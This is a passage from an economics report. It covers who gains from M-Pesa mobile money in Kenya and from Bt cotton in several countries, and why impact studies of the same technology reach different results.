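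The Ugandan trial was also a weaker test than it looks. The firm placed an agent in only 35% of the areas it was assigned, so even a sizeable benefit from having an agent would have appeared about a third as large.

### Where the fees go

M-Pesa earned 182.7 billion shillings (about $1.4 billion) in the year to March 2026, 13% more than the year before, according to the Nairobi Securities Exchange's *Safaricom Group Net Income Rises 61% to KES 73.7 Billion* (2026). Of that, consumer payments brought in 74.6 billion shillings and business payments 56.7 billion.

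Vodacom's *Reviewed Annual Results and cash dividend distribution* (2026) puts the profit belonging to Safaricom's shareholders that year at 95.6 billion shillings. The company's Kenyan business earned more, 119.1 billion, but its young network in Ethiopia is still losing money, so Kenyan customers are in effect helping to fund it. Shareholders received or were due 80.1 billion in dividends, or two shillings a share.

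Until June 2026 the Kenyan government owned 35% of Safaricom, Vodafone and its South African subsidiary Vodacom together owned 40%, and stock market investors owned the other 25%. On 30 June, according to Vodacom's *Update on the Acquisition of a Further 20% Interest in Safaricom PLC* (2026), Vodacom bought 15% from the government and 5% from Vodafone, raising its own stake to 55%. A Kenyan court had blocked the deal until 26 June. An appeal was still pending in November, when The Rio Times' *Vodacom Profit Rises 25.7% on Safaricom Deal* (2026) reported Vodacom's first results with Safaricom as part of the group.

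Bateman and colleagues describe the investors on the stock exchange as mainly foreign. Foreigners owned between 40% of Safaricom (if none of these investors are foreign) and 65% (if all are) before the sale, and own between 55% and 80% now. The government gave up its share of future profits on a 15% stake for about 204 billion shillings, at 34 shillings a share. That is roughly 17 years of dividends on the stake at the 2026 rate. Whether Kenyans gain from the sale depends on how fast M-Pesa grows and what the government does with the money.

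### What revenue per user can and cannot show

M-Pesa had 41 million active users in the year to March 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *Safaricom records Ksh.100B in profits as revenue hits Ksh.414B* (2026). Dividing M-Pesa's revenue by that number gives about 4,460 shillings ($35) per user for the year.

This is roughly the most Safaricom could have gained from each user through M-Pesa's fees, since agents' commissions, staff, equipment and taxes come out of it. If M-Pesa had the same 44% margin as Safaricom's whole Kenyan business, the company earned about 1,970 shillings per user before interest and tax. M-Pesa may well be more profitable than the rest of the business. It also gives customers a reason to stay on Safaricom's network, which raises income from calls and data. The estimate includes neither effect.

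Revenue per user is almost no guide to what users gained, as the earlier example of a village with 100 households showed, and household surveys don't fill the gap. In 2014 people in Suri and Jack's sample spent an average of 208 shillings a day each, so 1% of a four-person household's budget was about 3,000 shillings a year. A gain of that size would be similar to the fees, but the survey is too imprecise to distinguish it from zero. The data would look much the same whether M-Pesa's users kept most of the surplus or less than half of it.

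An average also hides who pays. In the six months to September 2026, 53% of M-Pesa transactions were free, as were 81% of payments to merchants, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). M-Pesa's revenue still rose by 13.6%, so the remaining transactions paid for the free ones. Fixed fees take a larger share of small sums. A charge of 23 shillings, about the average for sending money to another person, is 11.5% of a 200-shilling transfer but less than 0.5% of a 5,000-shilling one. CIO Africa's *Kenya Plans Cut In Mobile Money Fees To Drive Digital Finance* reports that transaction costs in rural areas can reach 6.9% of the sum.

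The central bank wants to cut the average fee to 10 shillings by 2028 (Ngugi 2025, *CBK plans to slash mobile money fees by more than half*). If all of M-Pesa's income from consumer payments came from such fees, and people sent no more money than before, the cut would move about 42 billion shillings a year, more than half of Safaricom's dividend, from the company to its users. That is an upper limit, since some of the income comes from other charges and cheaper transfers would attract more use. The government may hesitate to push for the cut because it relies on Safaricom to run payments for several public programmes, as Sommer and colleagues note.

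### Would more competition help?

Safaricom handled 92.3% of Kenya's mobile money in 2024. A common remedy for such dominance is interoperability, which lets customers of rival networks transact with one another. Without it, people join the network that their relatives use, and a smaller rival has little to offer even at a lower price.

*Mobile Money, Interoperability, and Financial Inclusion* (Brunnermeier, Limodio and Spadavecchia, 2023) studies what happened when African countries introduced interoperability between mobile money networks at different times between 2010 and 2020. Companies rarely keep public records of old fees, so the economists recovered them from archived web pages for 129 operators in 42 countries. Fees moved in parallel across countries before interoperability, then fell by about 20% for transfers within a network and 35% for transfers between networks. Almost all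 of the fall was on small payments.

Operators also had about 12% fewer masts than they would otherwise have had, and the share of the population that each operator covered fell by 18%. Rural and poor districts lost the most coverage, and people in the affected countries became less likely to send or receive remittances.

Many African masts have no grid connection and run on diesel, so switching one off saves the operator a lot of money. Suppose a village mast costs 100,000 shillings a month to run, and villagers make 5,000 transfers at 23 shillings each, which brings in 115,000. If interoperability lowers the fee by 20%, the same transfers bring in only 92,000, and the operator would lose money by keeping the mast open. Customers in town save a few shillings on each transfer, while the villagers lose the service. Operators tend to charge the same fee everywhere, so they can't raise it in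 the village to keep the mast running. In countries that also subsidised rural networks, Brunnermeier and colleagues found lower fees without the loss of coverage.

The Rwandan simulation of phone competition seemed to show the opposite, since a strong rival gave companies more reason to build rural masts. Both results can be right, because a rival with its own network competes partly on coverage, while interoperability makes a large network less valuable to its owner by letting a small network's customers pay anyone on it.

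A dominant provider doesn't always mean high prices, either. *The Hidden Costs of Digital Finance*, a study by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), compared the fees of 35 providers in 16 countries. Total costs to customers were lower in Kenya, Ethiopia and Peru, where one provider dominates, than in the more competitive markets of Tanzania, Uganda and Paraguay. IPA suggests this is because large providers have lower costs and the dominant ones are partly state-owned. Six countries are too few to settle whether dominance raises prices, and a provider can charge less than those in other countries while still charging far more than its costs. If state ownership did help hold Kenyan fees down, that effect may weaken, because the government has just sold three-sevenths of its stake.

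### Who kept what

People who used mobile money gained protection against bad luck, and the evidence is strong because it comes from both Kenya and Mozambique. There is moderate evidence that households headed by women became better off over the long run. The estimate that mobile money lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty is much less certain than its fame suggests. Users may have kept the largest share of the surplus, but nobody has measured it. People without a phone or a relative who could send money gained little, and some borrowers ended up worse off.

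Smallholders gained from mobile money by receiving remittances, but hardly at all through farming. In a trial in Mozambique, villages that became better off with mobile money farmed less. This is the only trial behind the claim, though the movement of Kenyan women out of farming is consistent with it.

Among domestic incumbents, the shopkeepers who became agents earned commissions, and the banks first opposed M-Pesa but later lent through it. Both probably gained, though these studies did not measure their profits. Established small traders may have lost customers to new traders. The Kenyan state fits none of the four groups, but it collected more than a third of Safaricom's dividends until 2026 and then received a large payment for part of its stake.

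Foreign owners did very well, and their share is growing. If M-Pesa earns the average Kenyan margin, their current holdings entitle them to between 1,100 and 1,600 shillings a year per active user, before interest and tax.

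## How much of the gain did foreign suppliers keep?

Safaricom's accounts show what the foreign owners of M-Pesa earn, but nobody has measured what its users gain, so any estimate of the owners' share of the surplus is a guess. Economists have measured both for a few other technologies. In the best-known estimate, innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the value of their innovations. Most studies of patented cotton seed in poorer countries found that the foreign supplier kept more, between 6% and a third.

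### How Nordhaus reached 2%

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates how much of the value of new technology went to innovators as profit above the ordinary return on investment. It covers American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep its price and earn more profit, or competition can force it to cut its price. If innovators keep most of the gain, rising productivity should therefore raise profits more than it lowers prices. Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially kept about 7% of the savings. He judged that this extra profit then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up, while the savings lasted.

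Suppose an innovation permanently saves $100 a year. The innovator earns $7 in the first year, and this profit falls by a fifth each year. At a discount rate of 9%, which reproduces Nordhaus's result, the savings are worth 100 ÷ 0.09 = $1,111 today. The innovator's profits are worth 7 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) = $24, or 2.2% of the savings' value.

The result depends heavily on both the innovator's starting share of the savings and how fast its extra profit shrinks. An innovator that starts with 40% of the savings and loses only 5% of its extra profit each year ends up with 26%. This could happen in a network with few rivals, because customers stay where their contacts are. M-Pesa still dominated Kenya's mobile money 17 years after its launch. An extra profit shrinking by 20% a year would have fallen to about 2% of its original size by then. A poor country may also lack firms able to copy a foreign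 technology, which would slow the loss of profit, but its courts may not enforce the patent, which would reduce the owner's share.

### From a cotton harvest to a division of the gain

Bt cotton contains a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis*, that makes the plant poisonous to bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton. The American company Monsanto patented the version that most countries grow and licensed it to seed companies, mainly Delta and Pine Land, also American. Farmers pay a technology fee for the gene on top of the seed price, so economists can measure the patent owner's income from it directly, which they can rarely do for phones or electricity.

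Smallholders who planted Bt cotton on the Makhathini Flats in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, kept 69% of the gain, and the seed's two American suppliers received the other 31%. Economists surveyed 100 smallholders there around 2000. Those who planted Bt cotton harvested 576 kilos a hectare, against 395 for those who didn't. At 2.75 rand a kilo, the extra 181 kilos were worth 498 rand. Bt growers also saved 32 rand on pesticide, so the total gain was 530 rand a hectare. The seed cost them 163 rand more than ordinary seed, which left them 367 rand.

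| Rand per hectare | Smallholders | Large farms, rain-fed | Large farms, irrigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cotton | 498 | 314 | 1,741 |
| Pesticide saved | 32 | 114 | 293 |
| Total gain | 530 | 428 | 2,034 |
| Extra cost of seed | 163 | 234 | 419 |
| Farmer keeps | 367 (69%) | 194 (45%) | 1,615 (79%) |

Cotton buyers gain nothing in this calculation because South Africa grows too little cotton to affect the world price. It also counts the whole fee as the suppliers' gain, on the grounds that one more bag of seed costs Monsanto almost nothing. This overstates their profit because the fee also has to cover marketing, administration and research.

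Smallholders did well partly because Monsanto charged them a fee of 230 rand a bag, while large farmers paid 600. Monsanto wanted to build a market among smallholders, whose conditions resemble those in the rest of Africa. At the large farmers' fee, Bt seed would have cost a smallholder about 400 rand a hectare extra, leaving her 130 rand, a quarter of the gain. If she sowed less seed, as another version of the calculation assumes, she would have kept almost half.

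Smallholders kept most of the gain on their own land, but they farmed only a small share of the cotton land. *Smallholders' Use of Bt-Cotton Under Unfavourable Context* (Fok Ah Chuen, Gouse and colleagues) notes that large commercial farms grow most of South Africa's cotton. Of the gain on all Bt cotton in the 2000/01 season, large farmers received 59%, the two suppliers 33% and smallholders 8%.

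### The farmer's alternative

Traxler and Falck-Zepeda, in *Introduction Of Transgenic Cotton Varieties*, found that American farmers kept between 42% and 59% of the gain each year, although Monsanto had a monopoly. They argue that even a monopolist must make the new seed more profitable than ordinary seed and spraying, because farmers can go back to those. The fee therefore has to stay below the value the gene adds.

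The suppliers therefore set fees according to how much the gene was worth in each place. The International Cotton Advisory Committee, an association of governments, lists savings on insecticide and higher yields as the main criteria for setting fees in *Prices of Biotech Planting Seed and Technology Fees for Biotech Traits* (2015). In Mexico the fee was three and a half times higher in northern Tamaulipas than in southern Sonora, where bollworms did the least damage. But a supplier can't set a separate fee for every farm or know in advance how bad the bollworms will be, so most farmers pay less than the gene is worth to them.

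In Argentina, suppliers of Bt cotton seed took roughly 79% of the gain, but the high price limited adoption. FAO's *Economic impacts of transgenic crops* summarises a study of two seasons there by the economists Matin Qaim and Alain de Janvry. Bt seed cost more than six times as much as ordinary seed. Farmers paid an extra $87 a hectare for it, and their profit rose by only $23 a hectare after that cost. By 2001 they had planted it on only about 5% of the cotton area. Qaim and de Janvry estimated that farmers would pay less than half the actual price, and that the company would have earned more by charging that. They suspected that it kept the price up to protect its price in the United States.

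### Patents, copies and a state-backed rival

Monsanto enforced its patent closely in Mexico. Farmers signed contracts not to save seed and had to use authorised gins, the mills that separate cotton fibre from seed. All the seed passed through a few gins, so Monsanto could check there whether anyone was keeping it. Even so, Greg Traxler and colleagues found that farmers in the Comarca Lagunera, an irrigated region in the north, kept 86% of the gain over two seasons. Most had small or medium-sized holdings and got credit and technical advice through an association.

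The suppliers' share in Mexico varied widely around the average. In 1997 there were few bollworms, and farmers gained less than $8 a hectare while the suppliers earned $70, or 90% of the total. In 1998 farmers gained $582 a hectare and the suppliers earned $56, or 9%. The share depended far more on the number of bollworms than on anything Monsanto did. The estimates also differ between versions of the research. ISAAA, a body that promotes biotech crops, cites an earlier version that put the suppliers' share for 1997 at 31%. The versions roughly agree on 1998, when the total gain was much larger.

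*Impact of Bt Cotton in China* (Pray, Ma and colleagues) reports a survey of 283 farmers in December 1999. Farmers kept 82.5% to 87% of the gain from Bt cotton, and Monsanto and Delta and Pine Land received about 6%. Chinese seed suppliers presumably received most of the rest. Consumers gained nothing directly because the government bought most of the crop at a fixed price.

Three things kept the foreign share low. The Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences had developed its own Bt gene and put it into more than 22 local varieties, which competed with Monsanto's. Chinese farmers mostly grew ordinary varieties instead of hybrids, so they could replant their own seed and other companies could copy it. The courts did little to stop either practice. Bt seed cost a little under twice as much as ordinary seed, and ICAC (2009) credits the low fee with how quickly the technology spread and farmers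 switched to local varieties.

That low share had drawbacks for China. The shares don't count the government's heavy spending on its own research. Monsanto also stopped breeding cotton there after 2000 because profits were low, and its improved cotton with two Bt genes, later the most popular in India, never entered China's approval process.

### Price caps in India

Monsanto sold the gene in India through a 50-50 joint venture with Mahyco, an Indian seed company. The joint venture licensed it to other Indian seed firms, which bred it into their own hybrids. Farmers can't usefully replant hybrid seed, and the government approved no rival gene until 2006. A 450-gram packet, enough for an acre, sold for about 1,600 rupees, of which 1,100 was royalty.

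Many farmers avoided the royalty by buying illegal copies for 800 to 1,200 rupees. Pray, Huang and Hu (2011), in *The Impact of Bt Cotton and the Potential Impact of Biotechnology*, give figures that imply illegal seed covered nearly half of India's Bt cotton area in 2005–06. They cite evidence that farmers using illegal seed earned less than those using legal seed but more than those using conventional hybrids. Estimates that count only legal seed therefore overstate the owners' share of the total gain.

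In 2006 the state of Andhra Pradesh capped the price at 750 rupees a packet, and Gujarat and Maharashtra did the same. The joint venture then cut its royalty to 150 rupees nationwide. Ten years later the central government cut the royalty from 163 rupees to 49, according to Business Standard's *Seed pricing*, and the joint venture threatened to re-evaluate its business in India.

Pray and colleagues estimated that farmers got 58% of the gain from legal seed in 2005–06, Indian seed firms 27% and the joint venture 15%. In 2009–10 the shares were 89%, 4% and 6%. The earlier split can't be quite right, because it implies that the suppliers made about 2,000 rupees on a packet that sold for 1,600. Recalculating with the reported price and royalty gives farmers about two-thirds of the gain before the price caps, as Qaim had projected, and the joint venture about a quarter. The caps still moved a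 large part of the gain to farmers. Monsanto owned half of the joint venture, so its own share fell from roughly an eighth to 3%.

The caps also changed the size of the total gain. Berrutti and Ruzzante (2025), in *Price Regulation and the Adoption–Innovation Trade-off*, compared states that imposed caps in 2006 with states that didn't. Adoption rose by 23 percentage points more in the capped states, and farmers' production costs fell by 24%. There was no seed shortage, but seed firms earned less from each new variety and invested less in breeding. In field trials covering more than 600 varieties, the yields of newly released Bt varieties fell by 30% in the capped states compared with the others. Berrutti and Ruzzante estimate that the poorer seed cancelled 31% of what farmers gained from the lower price.

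They also argue that the caps eventually left farmers worse off, because companies stopped bringing new genes to India. That conclusion is much less certain. It relies on projected losses from genes that never arrived, and companies had other reasons to stay away. In October 2009, for example, regulators approved an insect-resistant eggplant, but the environment ministry then put it on hold. That decision could have discouraged biotech companies even without caps on cotton seed prices.

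### Large profits from a small share

A supplier's profit depends on how many users it has and how much it earns from each. Its share of the surplus depends on how much it earns from each user compared with what that user gains.

| Place and season | Farmers' share | Gene owner and partners' share | Their revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996–98 | 46% | 35% | $80 million a year |
| Argentina, 1999–2001 | 21% | 79% | About $0.8 million a year |
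| Mexico, 1997 | 10% | 90% | $0.3 million |
| Mexico, 1998 | 91% | 9% | $0.4 million |
| South Africa, 2000/01 | 67% | 33% | About $0.6 million |
| India, 2005–06 | About two-thirds | About a quarter | 3.4 billion rupees |
| India, 2009–10 | 89% | 6% | 4.0 billion rupees |

In the American case the rest went to cotton consumers in the United States and elsewhere, and in India it went to domestic seed firms. India's joint venture earned more in 2009–10 than in 2005–06, even though its share had fallen by about three-quarters, because sales of legal seed had grown from 3 million packets to 30 million. It might have earned even more without the caps, since adoption was rising anyway. In Argentina the suppliers took most of the gain from each hectare but earned very little, because very few farmers bought the seed.

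A supplier can have a high profit margin and still keep a small share of the gain. On South Africa's irrigated farms, nearly all of Monsanto's fee was margin, but the company kept only 20% of the gain because the harvest grew so much.

These shares also aren't comparable with Nordhaus's 2%, because his figure covers an innovation's whole life and the cotton figures come from years when the owner could still charge a fee. If a supplier starts with a third of the gain and its income shrinks by 20% a year while farmers keep benefiting, its lifetime share is about 10%.

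### Bad seasons, debts, falling prices and resistant pests

Critics object that such studies cover a few good seasons and compare keen early adopters with other farmers. Subramanian (2023) writes in *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops* that existing work controls for neither problem. On the Makhathini Flats, wealthier farmers with more land adopted Bt cotton first, and researchers found no significant difference in yield between Bt and ordinary cotton in the dry 2002/03 season.

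In the South African example, if one season in three brings no extra cotton, the smallholder's average gain falls from 530 rand to 364. She still pays 163 rand for the seed, so she keeps 201 rand, or 55% of the gain instead of 69%. The result is the same if a third of the measured yield gain came from the adopters being better farmers. She loses money overall only if fewer than about one season in four brings the extra cotton.

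For India, the published shares imply that Pray and colleagues credited farmers with the same gain, about 6,750 rupees a hectare, in every season from 2002–03 to 2009–10, regardless of weather, pests or seed prices. The change in shares is therefore good evidence of what suppliers charged, but it doesn't show whether farmers' gains rose or fell. *Adopting Hybrid Bt Cotton*, a study of northern India, accepts that the crop succeeded but finds that its benefits were uneven across the country.

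An average gain can also hide the debts of farmers who lost money. Farmers pay for the seed at planting, often on credit, and a season without extra cotton leaves the South African smallholder 131 rand worse off, plus any interest. Most farmers can gain while a minority are ruined, so the farmers' large share is not evidence against the claim that Bt cotton drove Indian farmers into debt and suicide, although Pray and colleagues argue that it is. They also cite a 2008 study by Guillaume Gruère and colleagues, which is better evidence because it examined the suicides directly and attributed them to other causes.

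The assumption of fixed prices suits Mexico and South Africa but not the whole world. Pray and colleagues cite an estimate that Bt cotton lowered the world cotton price by 3%. A fall of that size takes 48 rand from the South African smallholder's gain of 367 rand, and a neighbour without the seed loses 33 rand. Cotton buyers gain what these farmers lose. The effect was far larger for soybeans that tolerate weedkiller, another Monsanto technology. According to FAO, consumers received 53% of the gain in 2001 through lower prices, seed firms received 34%, and farmers received 13% after subtracting the losses of farmers in countries without the seed.

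Estimates of farmers' gains are too low when they leave out some of the benefits. In China, 5–8% of Bt cotton growers reported pesticide poisoning, compared with 12–29% of other cotton growers. Bollworms also became rarer across whole regions, which helped farmers who had never bought the seed. In some villages, mirid bugs, which Bt doesn't kill, multiplied once farmers sprayed less, but the extra spraying against them cost less than farmers had saved.

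Resistance is a more lasting problem. By 2024 an Indian parliamentary panel was blaming low cotton yields on outdated Bt seed, whitefly and pink bollworm, one of the pests the gene was meant to control. A fixed fee takes a larger share of the gain as the gene stops working. At 49 rupees a packet, the Indian royalty comes to about 120 rupees a hectare, or 2% of the gain if farmers still earn an extra 6,750 rupees a hectare. If resistance wiped out nine-tenths of those extra earnings, the royalty would take 15% of the remaining gain. Farmers would have lost about 6,000 rupees a hectare, fifty times the royalty.

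## Why do careful studies of the same technology disagree?

Some studies of the same technology disagree because of mistakes, such as the coding errors in the study of Brazil's power grid. But studies without mistakes can also differ widely, because they may miss different economy-wide effects, cover different places or run for different lengths of time. Some kinds of result are also more likely than others to reach readers. Readers can often predict which way each of these factors will shift an estimate.

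### Gains and losses outside the comparison

Most studies compare people who have a technology with people who don't, and credit the difference to the technology. This works only if the technology has no effect on the people without it. Suppose 50 of the 100 traders in a market get phones. They earn 10 shillings a day more, partly by taking customers from the other 50, who earn 4 less. A researcher comparing the two groups would report a gain of 14 shillings a day. The traders together gained only 50 × 10 − 50 × 4 = 300 shillings a day, an average of 3 each.

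Comparing users with non-users measures the users' gain minus the non-users' gain, so it overstates the benefit when non-users lose and understates it when they gain too. Two cases from earlier sections show how large both errors can be.

| Case | Users gain | Non-users gain | Comparison reports | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traders in the example (shillings a day) | 10 | −4 | 14 | 3 |
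| Rice farms in the earlier example, 25 of 100 adopting, closed market (shillings) | 50 | −100 | 150 | −62.5 |
| Fishing boats in Kerala (rupees a day) | 184 | 97 | 87 | 133 |

The comparison even gives the wrong sign for the rice farms, and in Kerala it would miss a third of the average gain. Assigning the technology at random doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups can still trade and compete with each other afterwards.

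Comparisons of adopters with non-adopters miss the gains to consumers, because people in both groups buy food in the same markets at the same prices. Consumers probably gained the most from the Green Revolution, yet a survey of this kind would show the fall in food prices only as lower earnings for farmers. Estimates of consumers' gains therefore rely more on models than estimates of farmers' gains do.

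Researchers can measure economy-wide effects directly if they vary how many people around each household receive something. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, did this in rural western Kenya with cash instead of a technology. The charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 through M-Pesa to each of more than 10,500 poor households. The researchers randomly assigned groups of villages to have either one-third or two-thirds of their villages receive money, then randomly chose the villages. As a result, the amount of cash arriving within two kilometres of a household varied by chance.

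In dollars adjusted for local prices, the transfer was worth $1,871, and recipients' yearly spending rose by $339. Spending by households that received nothing rose by $335. These households didn't run down their savings or borrow more, and recipients gave them very little. Most of their extra income came from wages, because recipients spent their money at local businesses, which paid out more in wages. Prices rose by only about 0.1%. Egger and colleagues suggest that small businesses had time to spare, since the average one outside farming saw about two customers an hour. They estimate that each dollar of cash raised local economic activity by about $2.50.

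Business revenue rose by 65% in the villages that received cash and by 48% in the villages that didn't. But when Egger and colleagues compared the two groups directly, as a conventional trial would, they found no gain in revenue. That comparison is imprecise, but it would have led most readers to conclude that cash does nothing for local firms. The typical household in the area lives within two kilometres of seven other villages, so money easily moves between them.

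One of the five economists co-founded GiveDirectly, though the lottery left little room for that to influence the results. A bigger limitation is that cash from outside donors differs from a new technology. Nobody in the area lost customers because a neighbour received a transfer, whereas a trader with a phone can take customers from a rival. The experiment shows that effects on non-users can be as large as effects on users, but we can't tell from it whether phones or AI will help or harm non-users.

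### From a few villages to a whole country

Even a study that captures effects on neighbours may not predict what happens nationally. *From Micro to Macro Development* (Buera, Kaboski and Townsend, 2021) reviews research on how local effects translate to the national level and finds that gains can shrink, grow or go to someone else at a larger scale.

Gains can shrink when a programme expands and needs more of something scarce. A small microcredit scheme can bring in capital from elsewhere, but a national one has to compete for the country's limited capital. This raises interest rates, so the average borrower gains less than the pilot suggested. In a model of Uganda that Buera and colleagues describe, a subsidy for fertiliser and other farm inputs raises wages more when it covers the whole country than when it covers a single area. Farms in a single area can hire workers from outside it,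 but farms across the whole country can't all do this, so a local trial would understate labourers' gains from a national programme.

Some technologies become more useful to each person as more people use them. Among ten mobile money users, 45 pairs can pay each other; among a thousand, almost 500,000 can. A pilot in a few villages understates the gains from nationwide use because most of the people villagers want to pay are outside the pilot.

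Expanding a programme can also shift gains to people who never use it. In a model of free secondary schooling in Ghana, a larger supply of educated workers lowers their wages. Poor workers who never went to secondary school become more productive by working alongside them and earn more.

When a technology affects a whole country, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison, so they need a model to estimate the national effect. Evenson's estimate of how much the new seeds lowered food prices came from such a model. A village survey and a national estimate can differ both because they measure different things and because the national estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

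### Which places a study covers

Companies and governments rarely introduce a technology in random order. Suppose a power company could connect ten villages, where the gains would be 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 10. It connects the three villages with the largest gains and then runs out of money.

| What the researcher studies | Estimated gain per village |
|---|---|
| The three villages already connected | 90 |
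| Villages on either side of the cut-off | About 75 |
| All ten, if a lottery had chosen the order | 55 |
| The seven villages still waiting | 40 |

All four estimates are correct, but a government deciding whether to complete the rollout needs the last one. Early studies overstate what later places will gain when suppliers start with the most promising places, and understate it when governments start with poor and remote ones. Economists call the gain from extending a programme a little further the marginal effect, and it can differ greatly from the average gain.

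The method largely determines which places and households a study covers. The rule that Burlig and Preonas used in India lets them estimate the effect of electricity in villages of about 300 people, but shows almost nothing about towns. The Kenyan trial could offer electricity connections only to unconnected homes, so it left out the few families who had already decided that electricity was worth the full price. Dinkelman's slope method measures the effect on communities where the cost of building on hills determined whether Eskom wired them, and leaves out those that Eskom would have wired regardless.

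These differences can even reverse a result. Buera and colleagues describe a simulation by Townsend and Urzua in which people choose between working for wages and running a business, and the government offers a randomly chosen group a subsidy for becoming entrepreneurs. The people who start businesses because of the subsidy are mostly better suited to wage work, so running a business appears to lower income in the experiment. In the same simulation, running a business would raise the average person's income, and it raises the incomes of those who actually run one by twice as much.

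### When the researchers return

Suppose a mobile service is worth 1,000 shillings a year to a family. Half the villages in a district get it in year one and the rest in year four. A survey in year three finds a gap of 1,000 shillings between the two groups. A survey in year eight finds no gap, because every family now has the service and gains 1,000 a year from it. The later survey can detect only the lasting effects of the early villages' three-year head start, such as land they bought. The long-run results for bKash in Bangladesh looked much like this, once the control group had taken up the service without being taught to use it.

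This kind of catch-up makes a technology look less valuable than it is. But a shrinking gap could also mean that the benefit has faded, or that people and money have moved between the two groups of villages. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a group that still lacks the technology, but after ten years they seldom have one for a popular technology.

Short studies miss benefits that take years to build up. Buera and colleagues report a model by Fried and Lagakos of unreliable electricity in developing countries. In the short run, a power cut leaves machines idle and reduces output only slightly. Over many years, unreliable power discourages firms from buying machines or opening, and the model's loss of output is many times larger. This would explain why studies lasting two or three years find small effects. However, the long-run figure is a simulation, and it concerns firms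 more than households that use electricity for lighting.

Other benefits fade, so short studies overstate them. The first grain traders with phones earn extra profit until their rivals buy phones too, and Bt cotton became less useful as pests grew resistant. In trials of grants to poor people, the gains faded in some cases and lasted in others. According to Buera and colleagues, cash grants looked promising at first but had no lasting effect on earnings after nine years in Uganda and five in Ethiopia. Men who received business grants in Sri Lanka were still benefiting years later, as were poor women in Bangladesh who received livestock.

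A single year can also be unusual, as with the bollworms in Mexico. Zhang and Carter argued that a well-known study of China's farm reforms had credited the reforms with harvests that owed a good deal to the weather. Collecting data from more farms in the same year doesn't help, because they all had the same weather.

### Which studies get done and which get published

Researchers can only study places that let them in, and those places tend to be unusual. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) examines this problem using data on Opower, an American company that mails households reports comparing their electricity use with their neighbours'. By 2013, electricity suppliers had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

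In the first ten trials, households cut their electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used data on more than 500,000 households in those trials to predict the savings in the next 101, adjusting for differences such as income, house size and heating. Households in the later trials actually saved 1.26%, and the predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, a third to a half of the true effect. Across the later trials, Allcott found no correlation between predicted and actual savings.

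The early sites produced larger savings because suppliers in richer, more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Suppliers also began with heavy users, who had more electricity to save. Ten large, well-run trials all erred in the same direction, so agreement between early studies is weaker evidence than it looks.

This was an American programme, but Allcott found signs of the same problem in microfinance. Only about 2% of 1,903 lenders in a global database had taken part in randomised trials. These lenders were older and larger than the rest, made smaller loans and spent less on each borrower. Trials with them may overstate what an ordinary lender can achieve. The bias can also go the other way, because an innovative organisation may already run several good programmes, which leaves less for a new one to add.

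Selective publication can also exaggerate the gains reported by small studies. Suppose a technology truly raises incomes by 2%, and many teams run small studies of it, each with a margin of error of about 4 points. Only estimates above roughly 4% are statistically significant. If journals publish only those, about one study in six is published, and the average published gain is 5%. If each study were sixteen times as large, the margin would fall to 1 point, nearly all the results would be published, and their average would be close to 2%.

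Selective publication seems to have made "nudges", small changes in how governments present a choice, look more effective than they are. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online text on trial design, cites a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos. Nudges reported in academic journals raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those tested in 126 trials by two American nudge units raised it by 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples.

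### How well one study predicts the next

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, measured how much results vary, using studies of 20 types of development programme, including rural electrification. *Generalisability* reports that one study correctly predicted whether a similar study would find a gain or a loss 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Predictions of the size of the effect were typically wrong by about two and a half times the average effect. If a type of programme raises incomes by 4% on average, a forecast of the next result would typically miss by about 10 percentage points.

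Larger samples would not remove most of the disagreement. In slides from 2019, Vivalt attributed only 9% of the variation between results to sampling error and considered publication bias an unlikely explanation for the rest. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, which fits the idea that pilots get better results than the programmes that follow them. A few results were predictable. At least 90% of the time, bed nets reduced malaria and conditional cash payments raised school enrolment.

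Studies contradict each other outright less often than these numbers suggest. A forum post with the same title as Vivalt's paper, *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, quotes an early draft of it. After one study found a statistically significant gain, the next had about a 32% chance of finding another and a 7% chance of finding a significant loss. In the remaining cases, the result was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

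Vivalt's figures cover the size of gains, and nobody has produced similar figures for how gains are divided between groups. Farmers' share of the gain from Bt cotton ranged from 10% to 91%, so shares may be almost as hard to predict as the size of gains.

### Weighing two studies that conflict

A reader with two conflicting studies can go through these steps in order:

1. Compare the ranges as well as the headline figures. "No detectable gain" and "a gain of 10%" may be compatible if the first study was too small to detect 10%.
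2. Ask who could have gained or lost outside each comparison, and move the estimate accordingly. Lower it if rivals probably lost, and raise it if neighbours probably gained.
3. Ask which places each study describes, and give more weight to the one whose places resemble those in the forecast.
4. Ask how long after the technology arrived the researchers measured its effects, and whether the comparison group had it by then.
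5. Ask who chose the sites, whether a dull result would have been published, and whether anyone has rerun the analysis.
6. If the two still disagree, keep both and widen the forecast.

Lee and colleagues detected no improvement in living standards from electricity in Kenya, while Dinkelman estimated that it greatly increased women's employment in South Africa. Both studies compared whole communities, so jobs that moved between neighbours explain little of the gap. But far more of the South African families cooked with electricity. The Kenyan study also covered a shorter period, so its estimate may be slightly low, while doubts about Dinkelman's use of land slope to estimate the effect suggest that the South African estimate is too high. The Kenyan result is therefore the better guide to a poor household's first three years with electricity, and the South African result suggests a gain of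 uncertain size where families can buy appliances. A trial that gave some newly connected families an electric cooker would help show how large that gain is.

The procedure resolves several other disagreements more completely. Step 4 explains most of the conflict between early and late surveys of the Green Revolution. Step 3 helps explain why phones did more for sellers in Kerala than in Niger, and why mobile money did more in Mozambique than in northern Uganda.

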